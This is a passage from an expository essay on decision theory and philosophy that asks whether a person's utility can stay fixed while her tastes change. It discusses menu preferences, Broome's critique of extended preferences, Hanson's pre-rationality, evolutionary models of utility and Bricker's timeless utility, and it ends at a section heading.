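The agent chooses as if she will find out which state she is in before she picks from the menu. Suppose Mara, at nine, must choose a membership card for one free hour some years from now. She doesn't know whether she will then have her present tastes or those she will in fact have at fifteen, so her two ages can serve as the states.

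| Card | Tastes at nine | Tastes at fifteen | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| {chess} | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| {dancing} | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| {chess, dancing} | 3 | 4 | 7 |

No single ranking of chess and dancing could make the joint card strictly better than both of the others. If she were certain to prefer chess, the joint card would be worth as much to her as the chess card. The extra 1 is the value of being able to dance if she turns out to like it more.

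The last axiom excludes preferences that no set of later tastes could explain. Adding the waiting room to the chess card doesn't improve it, because Mara can't imagine preferring the waiting room to chess. It would then be odd for her to pay to add it to the joint card. She would use it only in a state where she liked it better than both activities, and in that state it would also have improved the chess card.

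On this account Mara's preferences never changed. At nine she already had a function, V, that allowed for a taste for dancing, and by fifteen she had learned which state she was in. This account is easier to test than one that relies on a hidden stock of skill, because an economist can offer her the cards when she is nine. If she will give something up to get the joint card instead of the chess card, her ranking at nine already allows for a taste for dancing. If she won't, and would see no advantage in having dancing available, a defender of fixed utility can't add the taste to V after she has acquired it.

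Even a successful test would not show how likely Mara thinks the change is. Suppose her figures are utilities, and she gives each state a probability of one half. The three cards then have expected values of 3, 2.5 and 3.5. Now suppose she gives the later tastes a probability of only one third, but her utilities in that state are twice as large, at 6 for chess and 8 for dancing. The expected values become 4, 3⅓ and 4⅔, all a third higher, so her choices stay the same. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski 2009) raised this difficulty and proposed letting the ranking of menus depend on outside information. *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (Sadowski and Krishna 2014) later presented a model in which behaviour does identify how a person's beliefs about her later tastes evolve.

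### How far can menus reveal hidden tastes?

A more basic difficulty is that Kreps's theorem doesn't determine the taste states themselves. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, showed this with an agent who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. Suppose that Mara ranks menus of chess, dancing and swimming in this way. Either of these sets of states explains her ranking:

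| Option | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dancing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Swimming | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three activities are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the A states and 3, 5 and 6 with the B states, so both sets rank the menus the same way. But the two sets have no later taste in common, because she is indifferent between two of the activities in every A state but never in a B state. An economist who knew her whole ranking of menus therefore couldn't tell which tastes she expected.

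Dekel and colleagues solved this by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose one menu offers either chess or an even chance of dancing or swimming, and a second menu adds another lottery, an even chance of chess or dancing. If Mara expects the A states, both menus are worth 5, because in each of those states something on the first menu is at least as good as the new lottery. If she expects the B states, the new lottery is the best option in B2, and it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. Her choice between the two menus can rule out one of the explanations.

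They proved that such choices determine the set of later tastes essentially uniquely, provided that each later taste satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Besides some technical conditions, the agent must also be indifferent to an extra option of tossing a coin between items on the menu. If the later tastes need not fit expected utility, other sets of states can explain the same choices. (In a later corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues corrected axioms that had been too weak for two of the article's three representations.)

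This helps the defender of fixed utility considerably, because a critic can no longer object that economists can choose the hidden tastes arbitrarily. It is less clear that Mara has those tastes in mind. Dekel and colleagues took no position on whether the agent foresees her later tastes or only chooses as if she did.

### Changing tastes, or a constant dislike of temptation?

Hammond's potential addict breaks Kreps's rule that a larger menu is never worse. Once he has tried the drug, he can stop or carry on, but beforehand he would rather have a menu that offers only stopping. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, built a theory for people like him. Their main axiom, No Compromise, requires two menus combined to be exactly as good as one of them. The addict ranks {stop} above {stop, carry on}, and is indifferent between {stop, carry on} and {carry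 on}. An economist can infer from these preferences, without asking him, that he expects to carry on. Mara preferred the joint card to either of the others, which violates the axiom, so the theory doesn't cover someone who is simply unsure of her tastes.

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that anyone whose ranking of menus is complete and transitive and satisfies No Compromise chooses among menus like a generalized version of Strotz's planner. His choices at one date reveal what he expects to do later, but an economist also has to observe what he does later to find out whether he is right. A sophisticated planner is indifferent between a menu and the option he will actually choose from it. A naive addict values {stop, carry on} as highly as {stop} because he expects to stop, but then he carries on.

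All this looks like a vindication of changing tastes, but Gul and Pesendorfer also gave an interpretation on which the tastes are constant. Their example concerned savings, and it carries over to the drug. Let the objects of preference be pairs, each made of a menu and a choice from it, and suppose that the sophisticated man always has this ranking, from best to worst:

1. Trying the drug and stopping, with no option of carrying on.
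2. Abstaining.
3. Carrying on, when he could have stopped.
4. Stopping, when he could have carried on.

He abstains at the start because he prefers the second item to the third. If he tried the drug, he would keep taking it because he prefers the third to the fourth. Both before and after the first dose, he finds resisting temptation so unpleasant that he would rather give in. His choices can't show whether his taste changed or he had this ranking all along.

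The two interpretations differ on whether blocking the man's supply makes him better off. If his tastes change, it helps the earlier self who planned to stop and frustrates the later self who wants to carry on. Strotz thought that a person over time was "an infinity of individuals", so judging such a policy meant weighing one self's utility against another's. If the man instead has a constant dislike of temptation, blocking his supply makes him better off by his own ranking at both times. This second interpretation gives clearer advice about policy, which is a reason to use it but isn't evidence that it is true.

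Gul and Pesendorfer found a similar result for cases where consumption can take any value in a range. Strotz's model can break down in these cases, so they replaced it with a model of self-control that fits any finite set of choices consistent with Strotz's theory, which means no one could distinguish the two from a finite record of choices.

### The first ranking of menus

Kreps's axioms, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, contain no date, so they allow Mara to rank the cards differently next year. At nine she ranks the chess card above the dancing card, by 6 to 5, and at fifteen she ranks the dancing card first, by 4 to 3. Learning which state she is in can explain that reversal. But suppose that at twelve she stops caring what her older self will enjoy, without having learned anything new. She would no longer give anything up for the joint card, and V itself would have changed.

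A function over menus can therefore cover changes of taste that Mara allowed for when she first ranked the menus. She can't have made that ranking before she existed. Before she was born, her parents might have picked a school with both a chess club and a dance class in case their child liked either, but that choice would be evidence of their own ranking of menus and their expectations about her tastes.

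## 1955 to 2009: looking for a ranking that comes before a person's tastes

Mara's parents could choose a school before they knew what she would like. Similarly, a defender of fixed utility would want Mara to have a ranking that stays the same whatever tastes she acquires. Welfare economists looked for such a ranking in the 1950s, though they wanted it for comparing how well off different people are. Many of them believed that preferences were the only possible evidence for these comparisons. But Mara and her brother each rank only their own alternatives, so neither ranking compares her situation with his.

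The economist John Harsanyi outlined a solution in 1955 and gave his most detailed version in 1977. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993), the philosopher John Broome found the same argument in work by Jan Tinbergen from 1957 and Serge-Christophe Kolm from 1972. The argument uses what economists now call extended preferences. An extended preference ranks pairs made up of an outcome and the condition of the person who gets it, including whatever caused that person's tastes.

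In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) describe two people in a restaurant, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. If they have extended preferences, each can also compare eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Greaves and Lederman think such comparisons make sense, though they may sound strange, because we understand someone who tells us that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, even though nothing John does could bring about either.

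Kolm argued that if two people's preferences differ, something causes the difference, and that cause can be included among the things they rank. Once every such cause is included, he claimed, their preferences must be identical. He called this shared ranking a "fundamental preference". Kenneth Arrow made a similar suggestion in 1977, proposing to count the ability to enjoy wine as a good, along with the wine.

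The recipe should work equally well for one person at two ages. Suppose that six years of growing up and some dancing lessons caused Mara's tastes to change. Instead of ranking chess and dancing, she would then rank "chess, for someone with the history of a nine-year-old", "dancing, for someone with the history of a fifteen-year-old", and so on. If Kolm was right, she has the same ranking of these pairs at nine and at fifteen, and it is a fixed preference behind her changing tastes. (Becker's extended utility function, which ranks goods together with stocks of personal capital, makes a similar move.)

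### Broome's semicolon

Broome argued that the recipe confuses what a person ranks with what causes her to rank it as she does. His simplest example is a person who cares about comfort, c, and excitement, e, and who gives comfort more weight as she gets older. At age t, her utility function is

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Comfort and excitement are the objects of her preference, but her age is only a cause of that preference, so Broome writes the age after a semicolon.

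Suppose she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. With natural logarithms, U is about 3.85 when she is forty and 3.93 when she is sixty. It is tempting to conclude that she would rather be sixty. But multiplying the whole function by 100/t gives

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, V ranks every mixture of comfort and excitement exactly as U does. But between forty and sixty U rises, while V falls from about 9.63 to 6.55. Both functions represent her tastes at each age equally well, so neither contains any information about which age she would prefer to be.

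Broome stated the rule behind this in general terms. Let x stand for the objects of preference and φ for the causes. Then V represents the same preferences as U, with the same causes, whenever

V(x; φ) = f(U(x; φ), φ), where f increases in its first argument.

Because φ also appears in f, an economist may stretch or shift the scale differently for each value of the causes. A person's choices under one set of causes don't limit how the economist may adjust the scale for another set.

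With the rule in hand, Broome reconstructed Harsanyi's argument. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The causes φ, if the list is complete, determine a person's preferences. Anyone subject to the same causes would have the same preferences, so one function u(x; φ) covers everybody.
2. People also have preferences about personal characteristics, such as their education or their ability at tennis. Call these characteristics χ, and add them to the objects.
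3. Preferences over this wider range have causes too. So one function U(x, χ; φ) covers everybody's extended preferences.
4. Therefore everybody has the same extended preferences.

Broome accepted that the function in step 3 is the same for everyone and that psychologists could in principle discover it. But step 4 doesn't follow, because the function represents many rankings, one for each value of φ. Two people with different histories still rank the pairs differently, and the function merely predicts each person's ranking.

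The mistake is easy to miss because the same characteristics appear twice. A person's education belongs to χ when she contemplates having it and to φ when she has it and it shapes her judgment. Broome wrote that he preferred an academic's life, with an academic's characteristics, to a financial adviser's life, with a financial adviser's characteristics, because an academic has some chance of contributing to knowledge. He had this preference because he valued knowledge, and he recognized that as a financial adviser he would not value it in the same way. He expected a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Kolm seems to have thought that people escape the influence of a cause of their preferences by contemplating it, an idea Broome called "a fantasy".

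A defender of Harsanyi might try to list the characteristics just once by considering only cases where the person judging a life is like the person living it. The academic then assigns the number to the academic's life, and the adviser assigns the number to the adviser's, which gives a single function W(x, χ). But when W is higher for one life than for the other, the two numbers come from different people's utility functions, and there may be nobody who prefers the life with the higher number. Starting from V instead of U could have reversed the ranking.

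Broome did not deny that a cause of preference can also be an object of preference. Mara may well wish she had grown up in a more musical family. She is then ranking possible families using preferences that her actual family helped to form.

Broome's other case was the economist Menahem Yaari's model of addiction, which resembles the models with stocks of past consumption. Someone consumes w₁ of whisky on the first day, then w₂ of whisky and b₂ of bread on the second. In Broome's simplified version, her utility on the second day is w₁w₂ + b₂, so the more she drank on the first day, the more she wants whisky on the second. Dividing by w₁ gives w₂ + b₂/w₁, which represents the same preferences between whisky and bread. Suppose she has 3 units of whisky and 4 of bread on the second day. If she drank 2 units on the first day instead of 1, the first function rises from 7 to 10, and the second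 falls from 7 to 5. Yaari had assumed that raising her utility on any day was good for her, other things being equal. Broome replied that the rise may come only from which function someone chose to represent her preferences. The same caution applies to Becker's stocks if they cause a person's preferences and are not things she has preferences about.

### Mara's two scales

Mara's figures illustrate Broome's rule without any logarithms. Take her original values at both ages, and add 10 to everything at nine.

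| What Mara gets | Original value | Value with 10 added at nine |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting room at nine | 0 | 10 |
| Dancing at nine | 1 | 11 |
| Chess at nine | 3 | 13 |
| Waiting room at fifteen | 0 | 0 |
| Chess at fifteen | 3 | 3 |
| Dancing at fifteen | 4 | 4 |

Both columns put chess first at nine and dancing first at fifteen. At each age, they also rank gambles the same way. At nine, a guaranteed hour of dancing is still exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of chess with the waiting room otherwise, because 11 is a third of the way from 10 to 13. But the best pair is dancing at fifteen in the original column and chess at nine in the other, where even the waiting room at nine ranks above dancing at fifteen.

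An economist who knew everything about Mara's tastes at each age would have no reason to use one column rather than the other, so her tastes at the two ages don't determine a ranking across ages. The numbers for such a ranking have to come from somewhere else, even though writing "at nine" and "at fifteen" into the list of outcomes makes it look as though she already has one.

They might come from Mara. At nine she can think about being fifteen and dancing, and if she has a view about it, she has an extended preference. She may have another at fifteen. But she forms the first as a girl who loves chess and the second as a girl who loves dancing, so they can differ for the same reason that Broome and the financial adviser differ.

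### What could fix a ranking across ages?

We could add a rule for lining up the scales. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve sets the best thing on a person's scale at 1 and the worst at 0. If we do this separately for Mara at each age, chess at nine and dancing at fifteen both get 1. Chess at fifteen gets three quarters, and dancing at nine gets one third. This gives a definite ranking across ages, with a tie at the top.

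The tie arises because the rule counts the best available option at every age as equally good. The tie also depends on which options are on the list. If Mara discovers skating at fifteen and values it at 8 on her original scale, dancing at fifteen drops to a half and ranks below chess at nine, even though her preferences between chess, dancing and the waiting room haven't changed at either age. A defender who relies on this rule needs some further reason to think it corresponds to a preference Mara has.

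Voorhoeve used the scale to describe extended preferences that themselves change. In his example, Paul is a struggling artist who could become a banker and would then have a banker's preferences. Paul now gives 0.8 to life as a struggling artist with an artist's preferences and 0.3 to life as a successful banker with a banker's preferences. After the change, he might give the banker's life a 1. His ranking can therefore change even though each life he ranks already includes the preferences he would have in it.

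Alternatively, a defender could measure something other than preference. If an instrument could measure the amount of pleasure in an hour from Mara's brain, we could use the readings to decide whether to add 10 at nine. Greaves and Lederman point out that a hedonist, who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasure, can compare people by comparing their brain states. But a ranking of hours by pleasure isn't necessarily Mara's own preference ranking, since she might have more pleasure at nine and still be glad to be fifteen.

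The defender does better to suppose that Mara ranks everything by pleasure at both ages. Voorhoeve describes two hedonists, one who enjoys music but not food and another who enjoys food but not music. They have the same extended preferences because both rank every combination of situation and tastes only by how much pleasure it yields. If Mara were like them, her extended preference could stay constant while she moved from chess to dancing.

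This would be a substantive fact about her, and people could look for evidence of it. Mara might be told at nine that a course of lessons will make her lose interest in chess and enjoy dancing more than she ever enjoyed chess. If pleasure is all she cares about, she should want the lessons. Many people would hesitate in her place, and Voorhoeve argues that they have good reason to. Someone committed to art wants to go on appreciating it, and doesn't see her love of it as something to exchange for a richer source of satisfaction. So some people may have constant extended preferences, but Kolm's recipe gives no reason to expect that everyone does.

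Broome found another argument for a universal ranking mixed in with Harsanyi's argument about causes. If Mara took on every characteristic of her brother, nothing of her own personality would remain. His life would therefore be exactly as good for her as it is for him, and the same goes for anyone else who took his place. So if one life, together with the characteristics of the person living it, would be better for Mara than another, it would be better for everyone. If people also prefer whatever is better for them, everyone must have the same extended preferences.

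Broome accepted all of this except the last premise. If a life is better for a person because she prefers it, the premise fails, since Mara's preference can't make her brother's life better or worse than a stranger's. If people only tend to prefer what is better for them, the premise has to allow for ignorance and confusion. Then at most rational and well-informed people would agree, a limit that both Arrow and Harsanyi acknowledged. Broome doubted even that. He and the financial adviser give different weights to knowledge and opulence, though neither need be irrational or short of facts, and he doubted that there is an objective fact about which of their lives is better.

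His reply to this argument is less decisive than his reply to Kolm, because it depends on what makes a life good. Someone who thinks only one thing makes a life good, such as happiness, can still hold that fully informed people would agree. But agreement under ideal conditions would not give the actual Mara the same ranking at nine and at fifteen, or any ranking before she was born.

In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) concluded that anyone who takes all evidence of wellbeing to come from preferences must give up comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. He thought we obviously can compare them, so he took this as a reason to look for the evidence elsewhere. Greaves and Lederman also reject the claim that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences, at least on the usual, fairly undemanding standards for being rational and informed. They argue that a theory of wellbeing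 built on extended preferences must do one of three unattractive things: override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons unsettled, or accept an odd account of how preferences and wellbeing are connected.

### Hanson's beliefs about the origin of beliefs

People get both beliefs and tastes from their genes and upbringing, but the argument for looking for something that comes before those causes is stronger for beliefs. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) starts from the standard Bayesian model, in which every agent begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for all the possible states of the world, and updates it as information arrives. In this model everyone knows everyone's prior from the outset. An agent therefore can't be unsure which prior she was going to get, so she can't use probabilities to reason about where it came from.

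Hanson, an economist, removed this obstacle by adding earlier times when the agent has no beliefs. For those times he imagined a "pre-agent", who doesn't yet know which priors people will get. The pre-agent's probabilities, called a pre-prior, cover combinations of a state of the world and an assignment of priors to people, such as "the universe is finite, and Mara gets a prior that makes a finite universe likely".

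An agent is pre-rational if her prior and pre-prior fit together in the following way. For any event E,

q(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E),

where q is her pre-prior, p₁ to pₙ are the priors that nature gave to each person, and pᵢ is her own. In words, her prior gives E the probability that the pre-agent would give it after learning who had received which prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the requirement as treating the details of one's own creation like an update.

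It follows that if E would have been just as likely had the agent received a different prior, that prior must give E the same probability as her own. It also follows that once she takes her own prior into account, she learns nothing more about E from other people's priors. A pre-rational agent must therefore think that her own prior correlates with the truth, and that other people's priors do so only to the extent that they correlate with hers.

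In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and they attribute the disagreement to their priors. If they are pre-rational, neither can believe that their priors were equally likely to have been switched whatever the size of the universe. Each has to believe that her own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe was more likely, and that the other astronomer's prior had no such independent connection to the facts. It is hard to see how either could justify this, since the ordinary rules of inheritance apply equally to both and nobody's genes depend on the size of the universe.

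Hanson also considered a gene for optimism. In an invented example, Mara has an even chance of inheriting her mother's optimism or her father's pessimism. As an optimist she would give a new vaccine an 80 per cent chance of working, and as a pessimist 40 per cent. The gene has no bearing on whether the vaccine works, so a pre-agent who understands inheritance gives the vaccine the same chance whichever gene she gets. For both of Mara's possible priors to be pre-rational, that chance would have to be 80 per cent with one gene and 40 per cent with the other, so they cannot both be. If the pre-agent's figure is 60 per cent, pre-rationality requires Mara's prior to be 60 per cent too, whichever gene she inherited.

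(*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* offers a similar case in which a drunk programmer has given an AI an "optimism" setting somewhere between −100 and +100.)

Hanson concluded that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. This conclusion requires them to accept pre-rationality, but not to share a pre-prior. A critic may object that the pre-prior also came from somewhere. If a biased process can discredit a prior, it can presumably discredit a pre-prior, and the search for an unbiased starting point may never end. Someone who thinks all reasoning has to begin with assumptions it can't justify may keep her prior even after learning how she got it.

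Nobody knows any genetics before birth, so Hanson let the pre-agent's probabilities reflect background information that the person acquires later. He used the pre-agent to state what a living person ought to believe about her origins, and wasn't claiming that Mara had beliefs before she existed.

### Wei Dai extends the condition to values

In 2009 the computer scientist Wei Dai discussed the paper with Hanson online and asked what would happen if the condition covered values as well as beliefs. He considered every version of a person that might have existed, for instance with a different mix of her parents' genes. He proposed to call the person "extended-pre-rational" if each version has the beliefs and values that a pre-agent would have after learning which prior and which utility function that version received.

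The requirement is much stricter for values than for beliefs. A pre-agent can change his beliefs when he learns what prior he has received, because the news may be evidence about the world. But Dai assumed that a utility function doesn't change in response to information, so the pre-agent must keep the same one whatever assignment he learns of. If every possible version of a person has to match him, they must all share that utility function.

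This would directly answer the question about birth. Mara's utility function before she was born would be the pre-agent's, and her current one would have to match it. But suppose that with a few different genes she would have still preferred chess at fifteen. Then the two possible Maras have different utility functions, so at least one of them would fail Dai's condition and not be extended-pre-rational, because she has a taste that depends on her genes.

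Hanson replied that one can define such a condition, but it is far less clear why anyone should satisfy it. Beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the person changes, but values are about the person, so it seems reasonable for them to change with her. He said he would be very interested in a proof for utility functions like the one he had given for priors.

Dai questioned whether the division was so clean. People's beliefs do change when only the people themselves have changed. The usual theory counts that as irrational, but it also counts a change of values as irrational, because decisions made at different times will then conflict. Dai suspected that a person's preferences have an objective part and a subjective part, but that the line between them may not fall between her prior and her utility function.

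Hanson himself noted that many combinations of probabilities and utilities produce exactly the same choices, so the line between beliefs and tastes is hard to locate from choices alone. Suppose Mara will give up twice as much for a dancing lesson that takes place only if Saturday is wet as for one that takes place only if it is dry. She may think wet and dry equally likely, and value a lesson at 4 on a wet day and 2 on a dry one. Or she may think rain twice as likely as not, and value a lesson at 3 in either case. Both accounts give the wet-day lesson an expected value of 2 and the dry-day lesson an expected value of 1. We can't tell from her choices between such lessons how much of her behaviour to attribute to a belief about the weather and how much to a taste for dancing in the rain.

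Hanson dealt with this by appealing to what "utility" and "probability" mean. Patterns of choice that come from changes in the person belong in her utility function, and those that come from changes in her beliefs about the world belong in her probabilities. He made a related point in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. If calling an event unlikely means something different from calling its consequences unimportant to you, then probabilities and utilities are different things, and we can't freely trade one off against the other. This is persuasive as long as we have some evidence besides choices, such as what Mara says about the forecast, but someone who defines both beliefs and preferences by choice alone can't use it.

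Hanson answered that conflicts between decisions made at different times are unfortunate but hardly irrational. Two people may have different preferences at the same time without either being irrational, and he thought the same was true of one person at two times. Dai said he had always regarded consistency over time as a standard part of individual rationality and would have to think about Hanson's argument. Others wondered why a person who could easily bind her future selves to her present preferences wouldn't do so. One reply was that a slave owner would likewise want to mould a slave's preferences to match his own, which is a poor model for how to treat one's future self.

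Hanson seems to have the better argument about Mara's tastes. If a gene unrelated to the vaccine makes one version of her more confident in it, at least one version has misjudged the vaccine's chances, but a gene that makes one version prefer dancing doesn't cause any misjudgment. Dai would need to show that changing tastes are a defect even when every decision is well informed, and the losses from conflicting decisions don't show that. Mara ends up twenty cents poorer when she swaps tickets at nine and swaps back at fifteen, but a brother and sister who disagreed about which ticket to buy might lose the same amount.

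### Natural selection as a designer of utility

If genes shape tastes, whatever shaped the genes came before the tastes. Some economists have modelled natural selection as though it picked a utility function for people to maximize their reproductive success. These models might seem to supply what extended preferences could not, a single, earlier standard from which human preferences derive. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) say a biological approach promises an "exogenous and invariant" utility function, meaning one that comes from outside the economist's model and doesn't change.

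These economists try to explain why people want anything besides descendants. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) do so with a model of one decision. A person can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is risky to obtain. He succeeds, meaning he survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if he accepts and q if he rejects. He sees only noisy signals of p and q, and has to interpret every signal by the same rule. Success is worth 1 to him, failure is worth 0, and eating may have a utility y of its own. Samuelson and Swinkels then look for the y that gives him the highest chance of success.

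If he interpreted his signals perfectly, the best y would be 0. He would eat whenever eating improved his chances, and wouldn't need to enjoy it. But suppose he has never seen a famine and underrates food's importance. His real chances are 80 per cent if he eats and 75 per cent if he doesn't, but he estimates them at 70 and 75. Without a liking for food, he turns the meal down. If eating is worth 0.1 to him in itself, he values accepting at 0.8 and refusing at 0.75, so he eats.

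A stronger liking for food isn't always better, since it will also lead him to take meals that are too dangerous. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the best y depends on his errors in close cases, where a small change in utility would alter his decision. It need not match the average value of a meal, or even the average size of his mistakes. They also argue that selection may favour a dislike of leaving available food uneaten. Information about whether to go hunting may be fairly reliable, while a run of good years is poor evidence that there will be no famine. A person who is moderately fond of steak but hates to leave one uneaten will respond to the information about hunting and mostly ignore the run of good years. This may explain the origin of the dislike of temptation that Gul and Pesendorfer used to explain apparent changes of taste, but it doesn't settle whether any particular addict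 has that dislike or a taste that changed.

Rayo and Robson treat natural selection as an employer who can choose its employee's preferences. Fitness, y, is the number of offspring adjusted for quality, and it depends on the person's action x and on a state of the world σ. (This y is not the utility of eating in the other model.) Two signals bear on σ. One, s, reflects what has stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a good source of energy. The other, t, is local information that the person picks up while alive, such as where the prey is today. The model then proceeds in order:

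1. Natural selection, which "observes" s, picks a utility function U that will maximize expected fitness.
2. The person observes t, but not s, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.
3. The state σ occurs and determines both fitness and utility.

If people were born knowing s, the best utility function would be U = y, and they would care only about offspring. If U could depend on every detail of t, selection could reward the right action in each circumstance, and people would be automatons. Rayo and Robson think neither case describes human beings. In the remaining case, they prove that, under certain conditions, U = y + α(x, s) leads the person to the best action for every t. The term α makes some actions attractive or unattractive in themselves.

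Rayo and Robson illustrate this with effort. Suppose that x units of foraging produce fitness of σx − x²/2. Someone who knew both signals would expect σ to be halfway between s and t, while someone who knows only t expects it to equal t. If s is 10 and t is 6, the best estimate of σ is 8, so the best amount of foraging is 8 units. A person who knew only t and cared only about offspring would stop at 6. If he also gets utility of 10x − x²/2 from the foraging itself, his expected utility becomes 16x − x², which is highest at 8. This added utility leads him to the best amount without his learning s, and it would also do so if t were 4, when the best amount is 7 units.

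### Why reproductive success was not Mara's first utility function

Rayo and Robson call the choosing in these models a metaphor for a long process of trial and error. People inherited different utilities, and the utilities that led to more offspring became more common, without anyone ranking anything by reproductive success. On this account, food, company and dancing did not come to matter as means of satisfying an earlier utility function that counted offspring. "Maximize fitness" describes which preferences spread. It is not a utility function, because a utility function represents an agent's preferences and natural selection is not an agent.

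Even if we take the metaphor literally, the criterion belongs to the employer. The person in the model has U from the start and never has the employer's objective. The two objectives also rank some choices differently. In Rayo and Robson's solution, people will give up some expected offspring for more food, and as evidence that people do make such trades, they cite the fall in birth rates as countries grew richer. Someone who has one child and goes dancing at weekends isn't making a mistake about a deeper goal of having as many children as possible, since she may never have had that goal.

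The models also do not support a constant utility function over each person's life. The agents in Samuelson and Swinkels's model and in Rayo and Robson's each make a single decision. There is no later date at which their tastes could differ, so the constancy is an assumption. Selection could instead favour tastes that change with age, if different tastes led to more surviving offspring at different ages.

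A defender of fixed utility could answer that the basic wants stay the same while the means of satisfying them change. Rayo and Robson distinguish what people want for its own sake, such as food, warmth, prestige and sex, from what they want as a means, such as money. Perhaps Mara always wanted prestige among her friends, and got it from chess at nine and from dancing at fifteen. That would be Stigler and Becker's account with a suggestion about where the constant tastes came from, and it would need the same independent evidence. Selection also doesn't settle when Mara's wants began. The genes that gave her a desire for prestige existed before she did, but in her parents, where they helped shape her parents' preferences.

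## 1980 to 2026: philosophers on choosing for a self that will change

If no single ranking came before Mara's tastes, a defender of fixed utility could try to build one from the tastes she has at different ages. Phillip Bricker did something like this in *Prudence* (1980), when he asked what makes a whole life prudent. He described a man who achieves every goal he set in his youth, but in old age thinks they were worthless. The man's life went very well by his early values but was wasted by his later ones. Bricker thought a judgment of the whole life should take both sets of values into account.

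He let the objects of preference be entire possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might go. At each moment t of her life, a person has a utility function u(t) over these worlds. If she is born at b and dies at d, her timeless utility for a world w is the average

U(w) = ∫ u(t)(w) dt / (d − b), with the integral running from b to d.

Ranking whole worlds removes some apparent conflicts between earlier and later desires. Someone ordering a large dinner may want dessert, though he won't want it by the time it comes. If he wants dessert only if he still wants it then, he already prefers the world in which he goes without. But people want some things whether or not they will still want them later. In another of Bricker's examples, a writer spends his life on a masterpiece, hoping it will make him famous after his death. On his deathbed he stops caring about fame and would rather not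 publish. As a young man he would have refused to leave the decision to his dying self, so Bricker counted the earlier desire as well as the later one.

He took an average because a sum gives too much weight to long lives. Suppose a man with cancer can live for 50 years, or for 51 years with the last in severe decline. At every time in his life, he rates the shorter life 101 and the longer one 100. Adding up the ratings for each year gives 5,050 for the shorter life and 5,100 for the longer, so a sum favours the extra year that he never wanted. The averages are 101 and 100, so an average favours the shorter life.

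Timeless utility is fixed in the sense that it is the same whichever moment of a life we calculate it from. But it may not match any ranking the person ever had, and Bricker himself called it an abstract and artificial perspective. It also gives no utility function for the time before birth, because the average starts at birth.

### When each choice makes the other look better

Timeless utility also depends on which life a person leads, because her choices affect her later tastes. Bricker's example is a philosopher who can take a teaching job in Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of country life, and would go on hating it if he drove the taxi. If he moved to Wyoming, he would soon come to love it and be far more satisfied with his life than he would have been as a taxi driver.

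If we judge both lives by the taxi driver's timeless preferences, New York is better. Bricker instead compared how well each life satisfies the preferences of the man who lives it, which makes Wyoming better. To defend this method, he imagined a pill that turns a man into a miserable slave and also makes him prefer whatever happens to anything else that might have happened. By his new preferences, every other life would have been worse, but it would be absurd to conclude that he was prudent to take the pill.

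In the Wyoming case, the man will be happy with whichever option he chooses. The philosopher Krister Bykvist discussed a case with the opposite pattern in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010). Suppose you are thinking of getting married. If you marry, you will prefer being single, and if you stay single, you will prefer being married. Bykvist argued that anyone who holds both that your preferences determine what is good for you and that you must prefer what is better for you risks inconsistency. Here is a simplified version of his argument.

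1. Suppose that marriage is better for you. Then you must prefer it, whichever life you lead. But if you marry, you will prefer being single. So marriage is not better for you.
2. Suppose that single life is better for you. Then you must prefer that, whichever life you lead. But if you stay single, you will prefer being married. So single life is not better for you either.
3. Suppose that they are equally good for you. Then you should be indifferent between them, and you won't be indifferent in either life.
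4. So neither life is better for you and they are not equally good. But you will have a definite preference in either life, and your preferences determine what is good for you.

Bykvist's solution resembles Bricker's. He concluded that how good a life is for you depends only on how you feel about it while you are leading it. Suppose that if you marry, you will rate marriage 2 and single life 5, and that if you stay single, you will rate single life 4 and marriage 6. The ratings that count are 2 for marriage and 4 for single life, so single life is better for you, even though you would prefer marriage while single. This avoids the inconsistency by giving up the requirement that you prefer what is better for you.

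But the 2 and the 4 come from different utility functions. If we add 3 to both figures for the married life, your preferences in that life stay the same, but marriage now gets 5 and beats single life at 4. Bricker explicitly assumed that the zeros and units of a person's utility functions can be aligned, both across times and across the lives she might have led. Broome's argument about the causes of preference gives a reason to doubt that her preferences alone could align them.

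Bricker also worried about a second pill, which makes whoever takes it completely satisfied with whatever happens. His rule seems to recommend it even to people who now find the idea abhorrent. He replied that such a sharp break in a person's preferences may amount to her death, so that the satisfied person afterwards would be somebody else. This reply helps less if the drug works slowly, because thirty weak pills taken over thirty years could lead to the same complacency without a sharp break. Bricker allowed that personal identity may come in degrees and that a full theory would have to account for those degrees, but he didn't work out how.

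### Paul's transformative choices

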